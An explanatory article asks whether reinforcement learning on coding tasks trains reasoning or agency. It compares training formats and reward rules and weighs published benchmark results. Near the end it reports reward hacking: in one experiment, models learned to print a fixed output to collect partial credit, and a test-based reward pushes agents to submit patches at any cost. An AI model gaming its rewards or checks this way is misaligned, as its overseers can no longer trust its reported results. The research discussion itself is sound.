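# Does reinforcement learning on coding tasks train reasoning or agency?

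## What training on coding tasks involves, and what "reasoning" and "agency" mean

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks (coding RL) trains language models by trial and error. A model attempts a programming task, a grader scores the attempt by running tests or comparing it with a known solution, and the training software adjusts the model to make what it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers do this after the model has learned from a large body of text and, usually, some worked examples. At first they mostly used short puzzles like those in programming contests. By 2025 they were also training models inside copies of real software projects, where a model reads files, runs commands and edits code over dozens of steps or more.

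Some see reinforcement learning on coding tasks as training in reasoning, because the model writes out long chains of thought and is rewarded for reaching a correct result. Others see it as training in agency, because the model acts on an environment, observes what happens and acts again. It might also be little more than practice at software work, or a mixture that nobody can separate. The answer matters for explaining why AI agents can now complete longer tasks, and for proposals to advance reasoning while withholding autonomous agency. People disagree partly because "coding task" covers very different exercises, and "reasoning" and "agency" each have more than one meaning.

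### One bug, four training formats

In an invented bug report, users of a calendar program complain that exported weekly meetings are an hour late after the clocks go forward in spring. The program's repository (the folder that holds all its code) contains 400 files. The bug is in one function, which finds next week's meeting by adding 168 hours to this week's, when it should add seven days and keep the local time. A separate file that sends reminders calls the same function and depends on the 168-hour spacing, so a careless fix will break the reminders.

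The invented project is small compared with those in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of 2,294 such tasks taken from real bug reports and feature requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. Those projects average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, but the developers' own fixes changed only about 33 lines on average.

**A self-contained contest problem.** This format presents the bug without its surroundings. The model sees a short statement asking it to print the local time of each meeting, given a start time, a number of weeks and the dates on which the clocks change. It chooses a method, writes a program and submits it once. A grader runs the program on hidden inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA on a model that went through several kinds of coding RL, describes one such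 setup. The developers kept about 3,500 problems from competition sites after dropping every problem that another model solved in all eight of its attempts. Each answer could run to 118,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), nearly all of them intended for thinking. An answer received either the full reward or none.

In a single-turn patch task, the model sees the bug report and the full text of the files that need changing, often with a few irrelevant ones mixed in. It writes one patch, which is a list of lines to replace, and the attempt ends. It still has to find the faulty function within those files and work out what is wrong with it, but it does not search the project and cannot run anything. When Jimenez's team gave Claude 2 the files that the developers had edited, it resolved 4.8% of the tasks, compared with 1.96% when a text search picked the files. Both figures are very low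 by today's standards, but the gap shows that finding the right files is a good part of the work.

Scoring varies more in this format than in any other. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) rewarded textual similarity to the developer's own patch. The NVIDIA team had another model grade the repair, since most of its tasks came without a working copy of the software. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used the project's tests. A calendar fix that gets the right time by an unusual route passes the tests but scores poorly on similarity.

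**An agentless pipeline.** Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, wrote a program that walks a model through a repair in a fixed order. For the calendar bug it would go roughly like this:

1. The program shows the model the tree of file names and asks which files look suspicious. It adds some files whose text resembles the bug report.
2. It shows only the headings of the classes and functions in those files, and asks which deserve a closer look.
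3. It shows the full code of those parts and asks for the exact places to edit.
4. It asks for several candidate patches.
5. It asks for tests that reproduce the late meeting, runs them, and uses them together with the project's existing tests to rank the patches. The top one goes in.

The model writes each answer, but the program decides what comes next and when to stop. The test results go to the ranking step, so the model never reads a failure and tries again. For training, a pipeline is a series of single-turn tasks, and developers can reward each one separately. Yang and colleagues rewarded two tasks, and left file-finding out of the reinforcement learning because the model was already good at it. As a "BugFixer", the model scored 1 if its patch passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. As a "TestWriter", it scored 1 if its test failed on the broken code and passed on the correctly fixed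 code.

A **multi-turn agent with a terminal** starts with the bug report and a sandboxed copy of the project, with no file open. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. The model types a command, reads the output and types the next one. It can use ordinary shell commands, an editing command, some search utilities and a "submit" command that ends the attempt. On the calendar bug, it might search for the word "recurrence", write a script that reproduces the late meeting, change the function, run the tests, discover that the reminders have stopped working, and revise the fix. The model chooses the order of these steps. The reward is 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not, minus a penalty for running too long. Intermediate steps receive no separate reward.

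The harness is the software that supplies the tools, prompts and control loop. It can be very simple. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes one with three tools and no set workflow, so that the model can discover good practice during training. Attempts can also be long. The NVIDIA team allowed up to 200 turns and 256,000 tokens. Researchers usually model this multi-turn format as a decision process in which the model sees only part of the machine's state. Golubev's team treats single-turn training as the degenerate case in which the environment never responds to the model's actions.

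The successful patch could be the same few lines in all three repository formats, but the formats differ in how much of the work leading to that patch the model has to do itself.

### From test results to a training signal

Most scoring relies on two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the broken code and pass after a correct fix. For the calendar there might be four, covering the spring clock change, the autumn clock change, a fortnightly meeting and a meeting that someone has moved by hand. Pass-to-pass tests check that the change hasn't broken behaviour that already worked, such as reminders. Jimenez and colleagues included a task in their benchmark only if the developers' change made at least one failing test pass, and a median of 51 further tests per task check that older functions still work. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub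 Issues* (2026), a patch on this benchmark must pass every test of both kinds, and a partial fix counts the same as no fix.

Training needs many attempts. One complete attempt, from prompt to scored result, is a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used way of learning from rollouts, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*. The software then computes an "advantage" for each:

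$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the attempt's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a cap limits how far any single update can move the model. Older methods trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which takes much less compute.

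Suppose the model makes four attempts at the calendar bug. The table shows their scores under two rules. The first is the all-or-nothing rule. The second, from *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), gives credit for the fraction of fail-to-pass tests passed, but gives no reward if any pass-to-pass test fails.

| Attempt | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Existing tests broken | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Partial-credit reward | Advantage |
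|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.41 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so attempt A gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73. The update discourages B, C and D equally, although B and C were half right and D fixed the export but broke the reminders. With partial credit, the average is 0.5, so the update is neutral toward B and C and discourages only D.

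A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is zero. Mehta and colleagues calculate that, under all-or-nothing scoring, if a model has a 10% chance of solving a task and makes eight attempts, all eight fail or all eight succeed 43% of the time. With a 5% chance, this happens 66% of the time. Partial credit makes many of these groups useful by giving their attempts different rewards. Developers also choose tasks to avoid the problem. The NVIDIA team removed agent tasks that its model solved in all 16 trial attempts, along with nine in ten of those it never solved. The model therefore learns mostly from tasks it can already solve some of the time.

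In its usual form, the update gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in an attempt. (Command outputs do not count, since the model did not write them.) In attempt A, the sentence in which the model realises that a week is not always 168 hours gets +1.73, and so do the command that opened the right file and any pointless detour. It takes many groups for the update to reinforce habits that recur in winning attempts more than incidental ones. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step, but with a single score at the end, the update treats thinking and acting alike. We therefore cannot tell from the update rule whether a training run improved reasoning or agency.

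### Two senses of reasoning, three of agency

"Reasoning" can refer to a format in which the model writes at length before it answers, and a program can check for this. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rewarded it for correct answers (checked by matching the answer or running the code) and for putting its thinking between designated markers. Below, "reasoning training" means training in this format, where the reward depends on the final answer and the model gets no outside feedback during the attempt.

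"Reasoning" can also mean the ability to make sound inferences, ones whose conclusions follow. Long reasoning is not necessarily sound. Mehta's team ran a model at its maximum thinking effort on a two-dimensional physics problem. The model decided that the problem was effectively one-dimensional, built a solver on that assumption, and checked it against data generated under the same assumption. The model produced plenty of reasoning in the format sense, but that reasoning was based on a bad inference.

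"Agency" is harder to define. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agent systems, notes that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted and that the term has been debated for decades. People discussing coding models usually mean one of three things by "agency".

*Agency as a format* means acting, observing the result and acting again. *RepairAgent* (2024), which presents an early bug-fixing agent, calls a system an agent only if the model plans and carries out its own sequence of actions, including calls to outside tools. The agentless pipeline does not qualify, because a hard-coded program sets the order of its steps. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) instead treats agency as a spectrum, where a system is more agentic the more its model directs the control flow. "Agentic training" below means training in the act-and-observe format, with a reward based on the final state of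 the environment.

*Agency as a competence* means carrying a long task through to the end. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists four marks of increasing agency, two of which describe this competence: reaching a goal without instructions on how to reach it, and making decisions that depend on one another over a long stretch. The other two are behaving as if in pursuit of an objective and affecting the world without a human in between, though the last has more to do with how people deploy a system than with what it can do. This competence is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. A model can have the format without the competence. Yang and colleagues note that agents trained from a poor starting point tend to misuse their tools or repeat the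 same actions endlessly.

*Agency as a disposition* means pursuing goals that nobody assigned. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses the term self-directedness, meaning freedom from outside control and the generation of one's own goals and means. Older theory also allowed for this kind of agency. *Active Inference* (2026) describes two definitions of an agent that the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings offered around the turn of the century. The weak one required autonomy, communication, reacting and taking initiative, and the strong one added attributes such as beliefs, intentions and a sense of obligation. AI research mostly adopted the weak definition, which the paper argues is too limited for how people now want to use the concept. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds persistence, meaning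 that a system runs for long periods and accumulates experience in an open environment.

The calendar agent has very little of this. Someone else sets its goal, it works in a sealed copy of the project, and its task ends at "submit". A model with the disposition might finish the export fix and then, unasked, start rewriting the reminder system. The reward in coding RL does not require that. The disposition could still emerge as a side effect, but showing this would take a different kind of evidence than a higher score on bug fixes.

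Writers often mix these senses. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) define agentic training by its format, a sequence of decisions in a changing and partly hidden environment. They then say that it gives models "autonomous agentic capabilities", and they include reasoning among these, which makes it a part of agency. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on a model called ROME, also counts multi-step reasoning among the "foundational agentic capabilities". It describes finding and repairing bugs as "atomic tasks" that build coding and reasoning ability, and says an "agentic solver" should emerge in a later stage, in which the model learns to maintain goals over time. On that description, repairing bugs both trains reasoning and prepares the model for agency.

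### Three ways to classify a training run

Someone who calls a training run "reasoning" or "agentic" training may be judging it by its format, by what changed in the model, or by what people later used the model for.

Format is the easiest criterion to apply, and developers mostly use it to sort their own work. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* classes single-turn tasks, including coding, as "non-agentic" training and multi-turn tasks as "agentic". *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another large Chinese model, classes contest programming as reasoning and repository and terminal tasks as agentic. The categories still overlap. The reasoning category in *GLM-5* includes questions written to be answered with external tools, which already involve acting and observing. The model also thinks before every tool call, so its agentic rollouts contain a lot of reasoning in the format sense. Zhang and colleagues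 sometimes sort by subject matter instead. Their table of training methods for software agents includes SWE-RL, a single-turn method that their own formal definition seems to exclude and that its creators presented as a way to advance reasoning.

Judging the training by what changed in the model, rather than by its format, comes closer to what most people want to know. Mehta and colleagues ask whether the model picked up domain knowledge or something more general about carrying a task to completion. What changed need not match the format. Xiaomi's team trained a coding agent in about 120,000 interactive environments and reports that its scores also rose in mathematics and general reasoning. The format was agentic, yet the training changed something that is also useful on tasks without tools.

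The NVIDIA team found a hint of the reverse. After single-turn repair training, its model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in a pipeline and from 49.8% to 50.8% in a multi-turn agent harness. The second gain is weak evidence because it averages four runs, and Golubev's team, working with a different model on the same benchmark, reports a standard error of half a point even when averaging ten. Every benchmark also has its own format, so a higher score in an agent harness could reflect better repairs, better handling of the harness, or both.

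Training can be classified differently depending on whether we judge it by its format or by how the model is later used. Yang and colleagues trained their model on single-turn steps, and as a pipeline it solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified. They then trained it further on 5,000 recorded agent attempts and ran it as a multi-turn agent, which solved 48.6% of the tasks at a single attempt (pass@1). The reinforcement learning was reasoning training by format but preparation for an agent by use, and the team describes it as the latter. If we judge by use, the label on a finished run can change because of later decisions, which other people may make if the model is freely downloadable.

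Which test to apply depends on the purpose of the question. Explaining why agents now manage longer tasks requires knowing what changed in the models. A developer that wants to train reasoning without agency has a harder problem, because it directly chooses only the training format but cares about what the model can do afterwards and how people will use it.

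## The case that it is reasoning training

Most of the work in fixing a bug is finding out what is wrong. With the calendar bug, the hard part is working out why the meetings are late and what else depends on the faulty function. After that, the edit takes a few lines. The model can gather facts by searching for a word or opening a file, but it still has to draw conclusions from them. On this view, coding RL mainly rewards good diagnosis. The habits this requires, such as forming a hypothesis and dropping it when the evidence goes against it, should help with a maths problem too.

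The developers whose results support this view describe their training runs but don't argue about whether those runs train reasoning or agency, so the argument here is a reconstruction from their results. Experiments can test it. If it is right, a model that practises fixing code without any tools should get better at subjects outside software, and a model that is given the relevant files should do about as well as one that has to find them with commands.

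### SWE-RL: training on pull requests without tools

SWE-RL, which Meta researchers released in February 2025, comes closest to testing the first prediction. Wei and colleagues used about 273,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. Each prompt contained a bug report and the full text of the files the developer had changed. It also included some related files the developer hadn't changed, because without them the model tended to edit every file it saw. The model thought at length and answered once, without tools, and the researchers scored its answer without running the code.

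The reward compared the model's patch with the developer's:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the edits are malformed} \\ \text{similarity}(\text{model's patch},\ \text{developer's patch}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical text. It is easy to compute because nobody has to build a working copy of each project, but it measures resemblance, not correctness. If the developer's calendar fix adds seven days and the model's adds six, the two patches are almost identical, so the model's patch scores close to 1 even though the program is broken.

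Other researchers have doubts about this kind of reward. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running tests wherever they exist and using similarity only as a supplement. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried the same textual score and found it unreliable below 0.5. A score from another model, which judged how close the two patches were in meaning, worked better. This matters for the classification because reasoning training rewards a correct final answer, while SWE-RL rewarded an approximation of one. Wei's team also describes the method as letting a model "recover a developer's reasoning processes", but the reward only compared patches, so the model could have earned it with quite different reasoning.

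The team trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B for 1,600 steps. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 bugs, or about 820,000 attempts in total. The run took about 32 hours on 512 H100 chips. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned a copy of the base model on worked examples of code edits, mixed with general training data.

The first repair test gave each model the right files and one attempt at each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The base model fixed 5.4%, the fine-tuned model 29.6% and the RL model 34.8%. The second test used a full pipeline, which had to find the files and then used tests to choose among many candidate patches. The fine-tuned model reached 36.2% and the RL model 41.0%, the best published result for a model of its size at the time. That is low by later standards. By January 2026, Xiaomi's team had reported 73.4% in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*.

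The more surprising results came from tests that did not involve repairing repositories. Wei and colleagues concluded that the model had developed "generalized reasoning skills" from software data alone.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using code libraries, from instructions (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
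| Using code libraries, from partial code (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 |
| Working out a function's input from its output (CRUXEval) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Working out a function's output from its input (CRUXEval) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Competition maths, strict answer format (MATH) | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Competition maths, lenient answer format (MATH) | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 86.49 | 85.26 | 86.82 |

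### How much of the gain was formatting

The main problem with this evidence is that nearly three-quarters of the headline gain on MATH came from the model learning to present its answers properly. The two MATH rows show a rise of 10.5 points under strict marking, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed form, but only 2.8 under lenient marking. The base model could already solve many of those problems and was losing marks for layout. The fine-tuned model's apparent collapse in maths also disappears under lenient marking, where it scored slightly above the base model instead of nine points below.

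The gains of 2.8 points on MATH and 0.33 on MMLU are not statistically significant by the team's own thresholds, which require a difference of more than 3 points on MATH or 0.8 on MMLU. These are the only two tests in the table unrelated to code, so SWE-RL offers no firm evidence that the improvement extended beyond software.

Formatting also inflates the repair results. Only 12.2% of the base model's answers contained correctly formatted edits, so most of its attempts failed whether or not the diagnosis was right. When the team sampled 20 answers per bug and took the most common one, the base model produced well-formed edits 44.6% of the time and fixed 16.6% of the bugs. The jump from 5.4% to 34.8% after training is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's reasoning improved.

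The comparison with the fine-tuned model is fairer, because both trained models formatted about 96% of their edits correctly. The RL model still scored about five points higher in both tests, which is roughly 25 more bugs fixed out of 500. Formatting can't explain that gap, so the repairs themselves must have been better in some way. But the two models learned from different material, so the gap doesn't measure only what reinforcement learning adds.

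CRUXEval is the best evidence for the reasoning view. It tests whether a model can trace short programs without running them, which is reasoning by any ordinary standard. The RL model gained 11 points on the first half and nearly 14 on the second, against a threshold of 3. However, the fine-tuned model gained almost as much on the second half, so a good deal of the improvement came from studying worked examples of code edits and did not need trial and error. CRUXEval also tests only reasoning about code.

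Wei's team also noticed the RL model questioning its own assumptions, trying alternatives and splitting problems into parts, including on maths problems. The reasoning view predicts these habits. But selected examples don't show how often the model does this or whether it helps, and the lenient MATH score suggests that it helped only a little in maths.

### Later runs on stronger models

Llama-3.3-70B was a weak starting point, with a lot of formatting to learn. A stronger model should gain less from better formatting, so it makes a better test.

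In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the model's average scores rose slightly in both a pipeline and an agent harness after single-turn repair training. The share of bugs the model fixed at least once in four attempts also rose, by 2.2 points in the pipeline and 0.8 in the agent harness. These gains are much smaller than SWE-RL's. NVIDIA's team concludes that better repair alone can carry over from one harness to another, which is also the premise of Kimi-Dev.

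The same developers found a similar effect earlier in training, when the model was learning from worked examples. Training on recorded agent attempts alone produced a score of 48.9% in the agent harness. Adding single-turn examples raised the score to 49.9%, and the share of bugs fixed at least once in four attempts from 62.8% to 65.2%. In the final mixture, only the single-turn examples included written thinking. This fits the idea that a model can learn to diagnose bugs in one format and use the skill in another, though extra examples of any kind might have helped.

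All of this evidence comes from software tasks. Outside software, the later evidence mostly counts against the strong version of the claim, as do the stage-by-stage scores in *Nemotron-Cascade*. *Falcon-H1R* (2026), a report on another reasoning model, compared reinforcement learning on code alone with the same training on maths alone. Training on code gave the best coding scores, but it improved performance in other subjects much less than training on maths did. The tasks were coding problems rather than whole repositories, so the result doesn't settle what repository training does. It still counts against the reasoning view, because such problems are about as close to pure reasoning as coding tasks get, and what the model learned from them seems to have been partly tied to code.

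### Do tools only supply facts?

The second prediction was that giving a model the relevant files should work about as well as letting it look for them. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) took 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and wrote 64,000-token prompts, each containing every file that the correct fix needed to change. The model had one chance to write a patch. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed none of the bugs this way, though it had fixed 31 of 100 as an agent with a command line. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model, fixed 7% from the long prompts.

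On its face, this counts against the idea that tools only supply facts, since the model had the facts and failed anyway, but many of the patches failed because of clerical errors. Some had the wrong line numbers in their headers, and others tried to change files that did not exist. An agent that makes such an error can see the error message and try again. Formatting may therefore make single-turn reasoning look worse here than it is. It had the opposite effect on SWE-RL's result, where it made training look better for reasoning than it was.

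The prompts were also much longer than the agents' attempts, which generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens because the model opened only what seemed relevant. Raju and colleagues attribute the agents' success mainly to splitting the task into short steps. SWE-RL's result supports this explanation. Its model had practised the edit format and received the right files with less padding, and it fixed over a third of the bugs in a single turn. The models and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison, but single-turn repair is clearly possible when the prompt is manageable.

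Besides supplying facts, tools seem to help a model limit how much it reads and notice its mistakes. A defender of the reasoning view can reply that deciding which file to open next is itself a fairly demanding inference. I think this describes debugging correctly, but it weakens the original claim. If some of the important reasoning consists of choosing actions and reacting to their results, single-turn training leaves it out.

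### From repository data to terminals

SWE-RL shows that data from real repositories can train reasoning, at least about code. Its method is single-turn throughout and its model never used a terminal, so the paper leaves open whether training in a terminal also trains reasoning.

The closest evidence on terminals is Xiaomi's finding that maths and general reasoning scores rose as its coding agent trained. The team interprets this as evidence that agentic training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities". That would support the reasoning view, since answering a maths question doesn't require a terminal. But the agent was both thinking and acting throughout training, so the result doesn't show which of the two raised the scores. Some of the rise may also come from better-presented answers, a possibility raised by SWE-RL's MATH scores.

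The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) offers less support for this case. It compares an Alibaba model specialised for agentic coding with its general-purpose counterpart. The coding model did slightly better on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and on one version of MMLU, and scored about the same on three other tests of knowledge and reasoning. Specialising in code evidently did little harm, but it did not make the model much better at general reasoning. The two models differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

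Wei's team saw the single-turn format as a limitation, noting that a fixed pipeline keeps the model from learning through feedback and from considering a problem as a whole. They planned to move to agentic reinforcement learning, in which the model would learn to find and repair bugs by itself and could run code in the repository.

In October 2025 Meta introduced Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model. *CWM* (2025) describes training it on coding, maths and multi-turn software engineering together, and calls the whole mixture "multitask reasoning RL", although some of the tasks were agentic in format. The model did well in maths, scoring 76.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition. Because maths was part of the training, the score is not evidence of what the software tasks contributed.

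Two months later, in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave one model a command line and an editor and trained it both to plant bugs in real projects and to repair them. A repair earned +1 if all the tests passed and −1 otherwise, so similarity to a developer's patch no longer counted. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. In training it had worked from tests and never from written bug reports, so something it learned carried over to bugs described in ordinary language. But the team reported results only on software benchmarks, not on the maths and general-knowledge tests that had supported SWE-RL's broader claim.

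## The case that it is agency training

The case that coding RL trains agency starts from the fact that what an agent knows depends on what it has done, so it can't score well without learning which actions to take. A model that repairs the calendar from a fixed prompt can use only what the prompt contains. If the prompt leaves out the reminder file, the model can't discover by reasoning that the reminders depend on the faulty function. An agent with a terminal can find this out by searching for every place that calls the function.

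### A decision process with a hidden state

Golubev and colleagues describe the difference with a standard model of sequential choice, the partially observable Markov decision process. For a coding agent, it has these parts:

- The state, $z_t$, is the full condition of the machine at step $t$, including every file and running program. The model never sees all of it.
- An action, $a_t$, is one command, along with any reasoning the model writes before it.
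- An observation, $o_t$, is what comes back: the command's output, any error messages and a code for success or failure. The first observation, $o_0$, contains the bug report.
- The reward, $R$, is zero at every step except the last, when the tests run.

The model chooses each action on the basis of everything it has done and seen so far:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$$

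Here $h_t$ is the history and $\pi$ is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. In a single-turn task, the history contains only the prompt, and the attempt ends after the model takes one action, which is its entire answer. Even if every token counts as a separate action, the model gets back only the token it has just written. Golubev's team calls single-turn tasks a degenerate case because the environment never returns new information.

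Zhang and colleagues draw the same contrast in their survey, and add that an agent's actions, unlike plain text, can acquire information and change the environment. The calendar agent acquires information when it searches for callers of the function, and changes the environment when it edits the function. Agents often do one in order to do the other. For example, the calendar agent might add a line that prints the computed time to see where the hour is lost.

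This argument shows that the two formats pose different problems, but not that a model learns something different from them. The mathematics doesn't rule out an agent that uses its first few commands to print every relevant file and then reasons exactly as it would have if those files had been in its prompt. Only experiments can show whether trained agents do more than this.

### Which action earned the reward?

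The reward comes at the end of an attempt, so the training software has to spread it over everything that came before. This is called the credit assignment problem. The usual update, described earlier, avoids it by giving every token in an attempt the same advantage, which works tolerably for short answers and less well for long ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) reports that a solution to a hard competition maths problem typically takes one turn and 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, while an attempt at a repository task takes 20 to 100 turns or more and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If the calendar agent makes one bad edit at turn 3, works sensibly for 60 turns without noticing it, and fails, the update discourages the sensible turns as much as the edit.

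Length is only part of the difficulty. A trainer can often check a line of a maths solution by itself, or stop the solution halfway and sample several continuations to see how promising it was. Restarting a repair from the middle means restoring the files and the programs that were running, as well as the text. The individual steps of a repair are also hard to judge. The value of searching for "recurrence" depends on what the search returns, and a step that finds nothing may still have been a good choice because it rules out a possible cause. Chenchen Zhang warns that length doesn't fully explain the noise in the update, which also depends on how the attempts vary and on the baseline that the software subtracts.

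Supporters of the agency view can argue that the delayed reward makes a model likely to learn general working habits, because the update mainly reinforces habits that recur across many winning attempts. Reproducing the bug before editing, or running the existing tests before submitting, can help on almost any project. Careful thought can also help on almost any project, so this doesn't rule out the reasoning view.

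### Two agents trained on test results

Golubev's team started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified as an agent. Many of the model's early failures were badly formatted commands that the harness couldn't read, so the team first fine-tuned it on 6,548 of its own successful attempts, leaving out the turns that had caused formatting errors. This raised its score to 20.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.7% with a limit of 40 turns, and to 39.0% in a second stage with 80 turns and a longer context. The share of bugs that the model fixed at least once in ten attempts also rose, from 43.0% to 58.4%. Formatting probably explains less of this gain than it did in SWE-RL, because fine-tuning had already reduced the formatting errors.

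In the second stage, the agent took more steps and ended more of its attempts by submitting a patch. But the extra stage made no clear difference on two other sets of tasks that the team had kept out of training. The score went from 36.5% to 35.0% on one and from 31.2% to 31.7% on the other, with both changes within the margin of error. These results make it less clear that the agent had learned to carry on for longer.

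*DeepSWE-Preview*, released in July 2025, is a cleaner case because its developers trained it from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning alone. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that the training used 4,500 repository tasks and took six days on 64 H100 chips. An attempt earned 1 if the patch passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 runs. The developers also report a score of 59%, but for that figure the model attempted each bug 16 times, and a separate step used another model and generated tests to pick the best attempt.

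During training, the model's behaviour changed in ways that fit the agency view. It came to write less at each step but take more steps. It spent around 2,000 tokens on working out the cause of a bug and only 100 to 200 on routine steps such as scrolling through a file. It also began to test edge cases and to look for existing tests that its patch might break, though training did not reward these habits separately. Giving the finished agent more room to think, by raising its limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, added two points at most.

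But Together AI also trained the same model with its thinking mode off, and saw limited improvement. The developers suspect that this might reflect the model's size. Still, it suggests that the agent needed its written reasoning to learn to act, and the developers describe the result as "pure RL-driven reasoning".

The two teams disagree about whether to train on attempts that reach the length limit. Together AI excluded them so that the model would be rewarded only for work it had deliberately submitted, and found that training became more stable. Golubev and colleagues warn that the agent is often stuck repeating itself in such attempts. If they are excluded, the agent isn't penalized for repeating itself and may do it more often. They also note that their own reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when it is unlikely to work, because giving up earns nothing.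 Knowing when to change course or stop is part of agency as a competence, and a test-based reward doesn't automatically teach it.

### Kimi K2.7 Code and 1,700 expert-written tasks

The most detailed evidence for the agency view comes from Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, in October 2026. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, using only reinforcement learning on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks. In a terminal task, the agent must produce a finished product in a working system, and hidden checks then test the result. Experts wrote the tasks, and each specification lists individually testable requirements, including what must stay the same.

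The run was small. The model went through the tasks about once and made eight attempts at each, roughly 14,000 in all. SWE-RL used about 820,000 attempts, though each was a single answer and so took much less compute. The run also trained only a small set of added weights and kept the original model's weights fixed.

The reward is the partial-credit rule from the earlier calendar example, in which a single broken pass-to-pass test cancels all the credit, so the model can never gain by breaking old features to add new ones. The terminal tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, and their reward is the fraction of checks passed.

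The team chose partial credit to reduce the number of groups that teach the model nothing because every attempt earns the same reward. The 43% figure given earlier, for eight attempts at a 10% success rate, comes from a short formula. If the model solves a task with probability $q$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance that they all get the same pass/fail result is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

The first term is the chance that all eight attempts pass, and the second is the chance that all eight fail. At a 10% success rate, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or 43%. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups are useless. The formula is symmetrical, so 43% of groups are also useless for a task that the model solves 90% of the time. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that careful selection can avoid such tasks but can't extract a pass/fail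 signal from a task that the model never solves. Partial credit can provide a signal for that task, as long as some attempts get further than others.

Mehta's team did not train a second model with a pass/fail reward, so nobody knows how much the partial credit helped. Other evidence is discouraging. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards on single-turn programming problems. In their main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the final scores were almost equal, at 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without. With another model, partial credit scored lower, at 44.2% against 46.4%. They argue that this is because a program that passes more tests isn't always closer to being correct. A crude shortcut may pass most of the tests, while a program with one small mistake may fail many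 of them.

Models can also exploit partial credit. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program earned a reward of 0.2 if it ran without crashing but gave the wrong answer. The models learned to submit programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed output, such as "0". The Surge AI tasks are less vulnerable to this because each check corresponds to a stated requirement, so an empty program should earn little.

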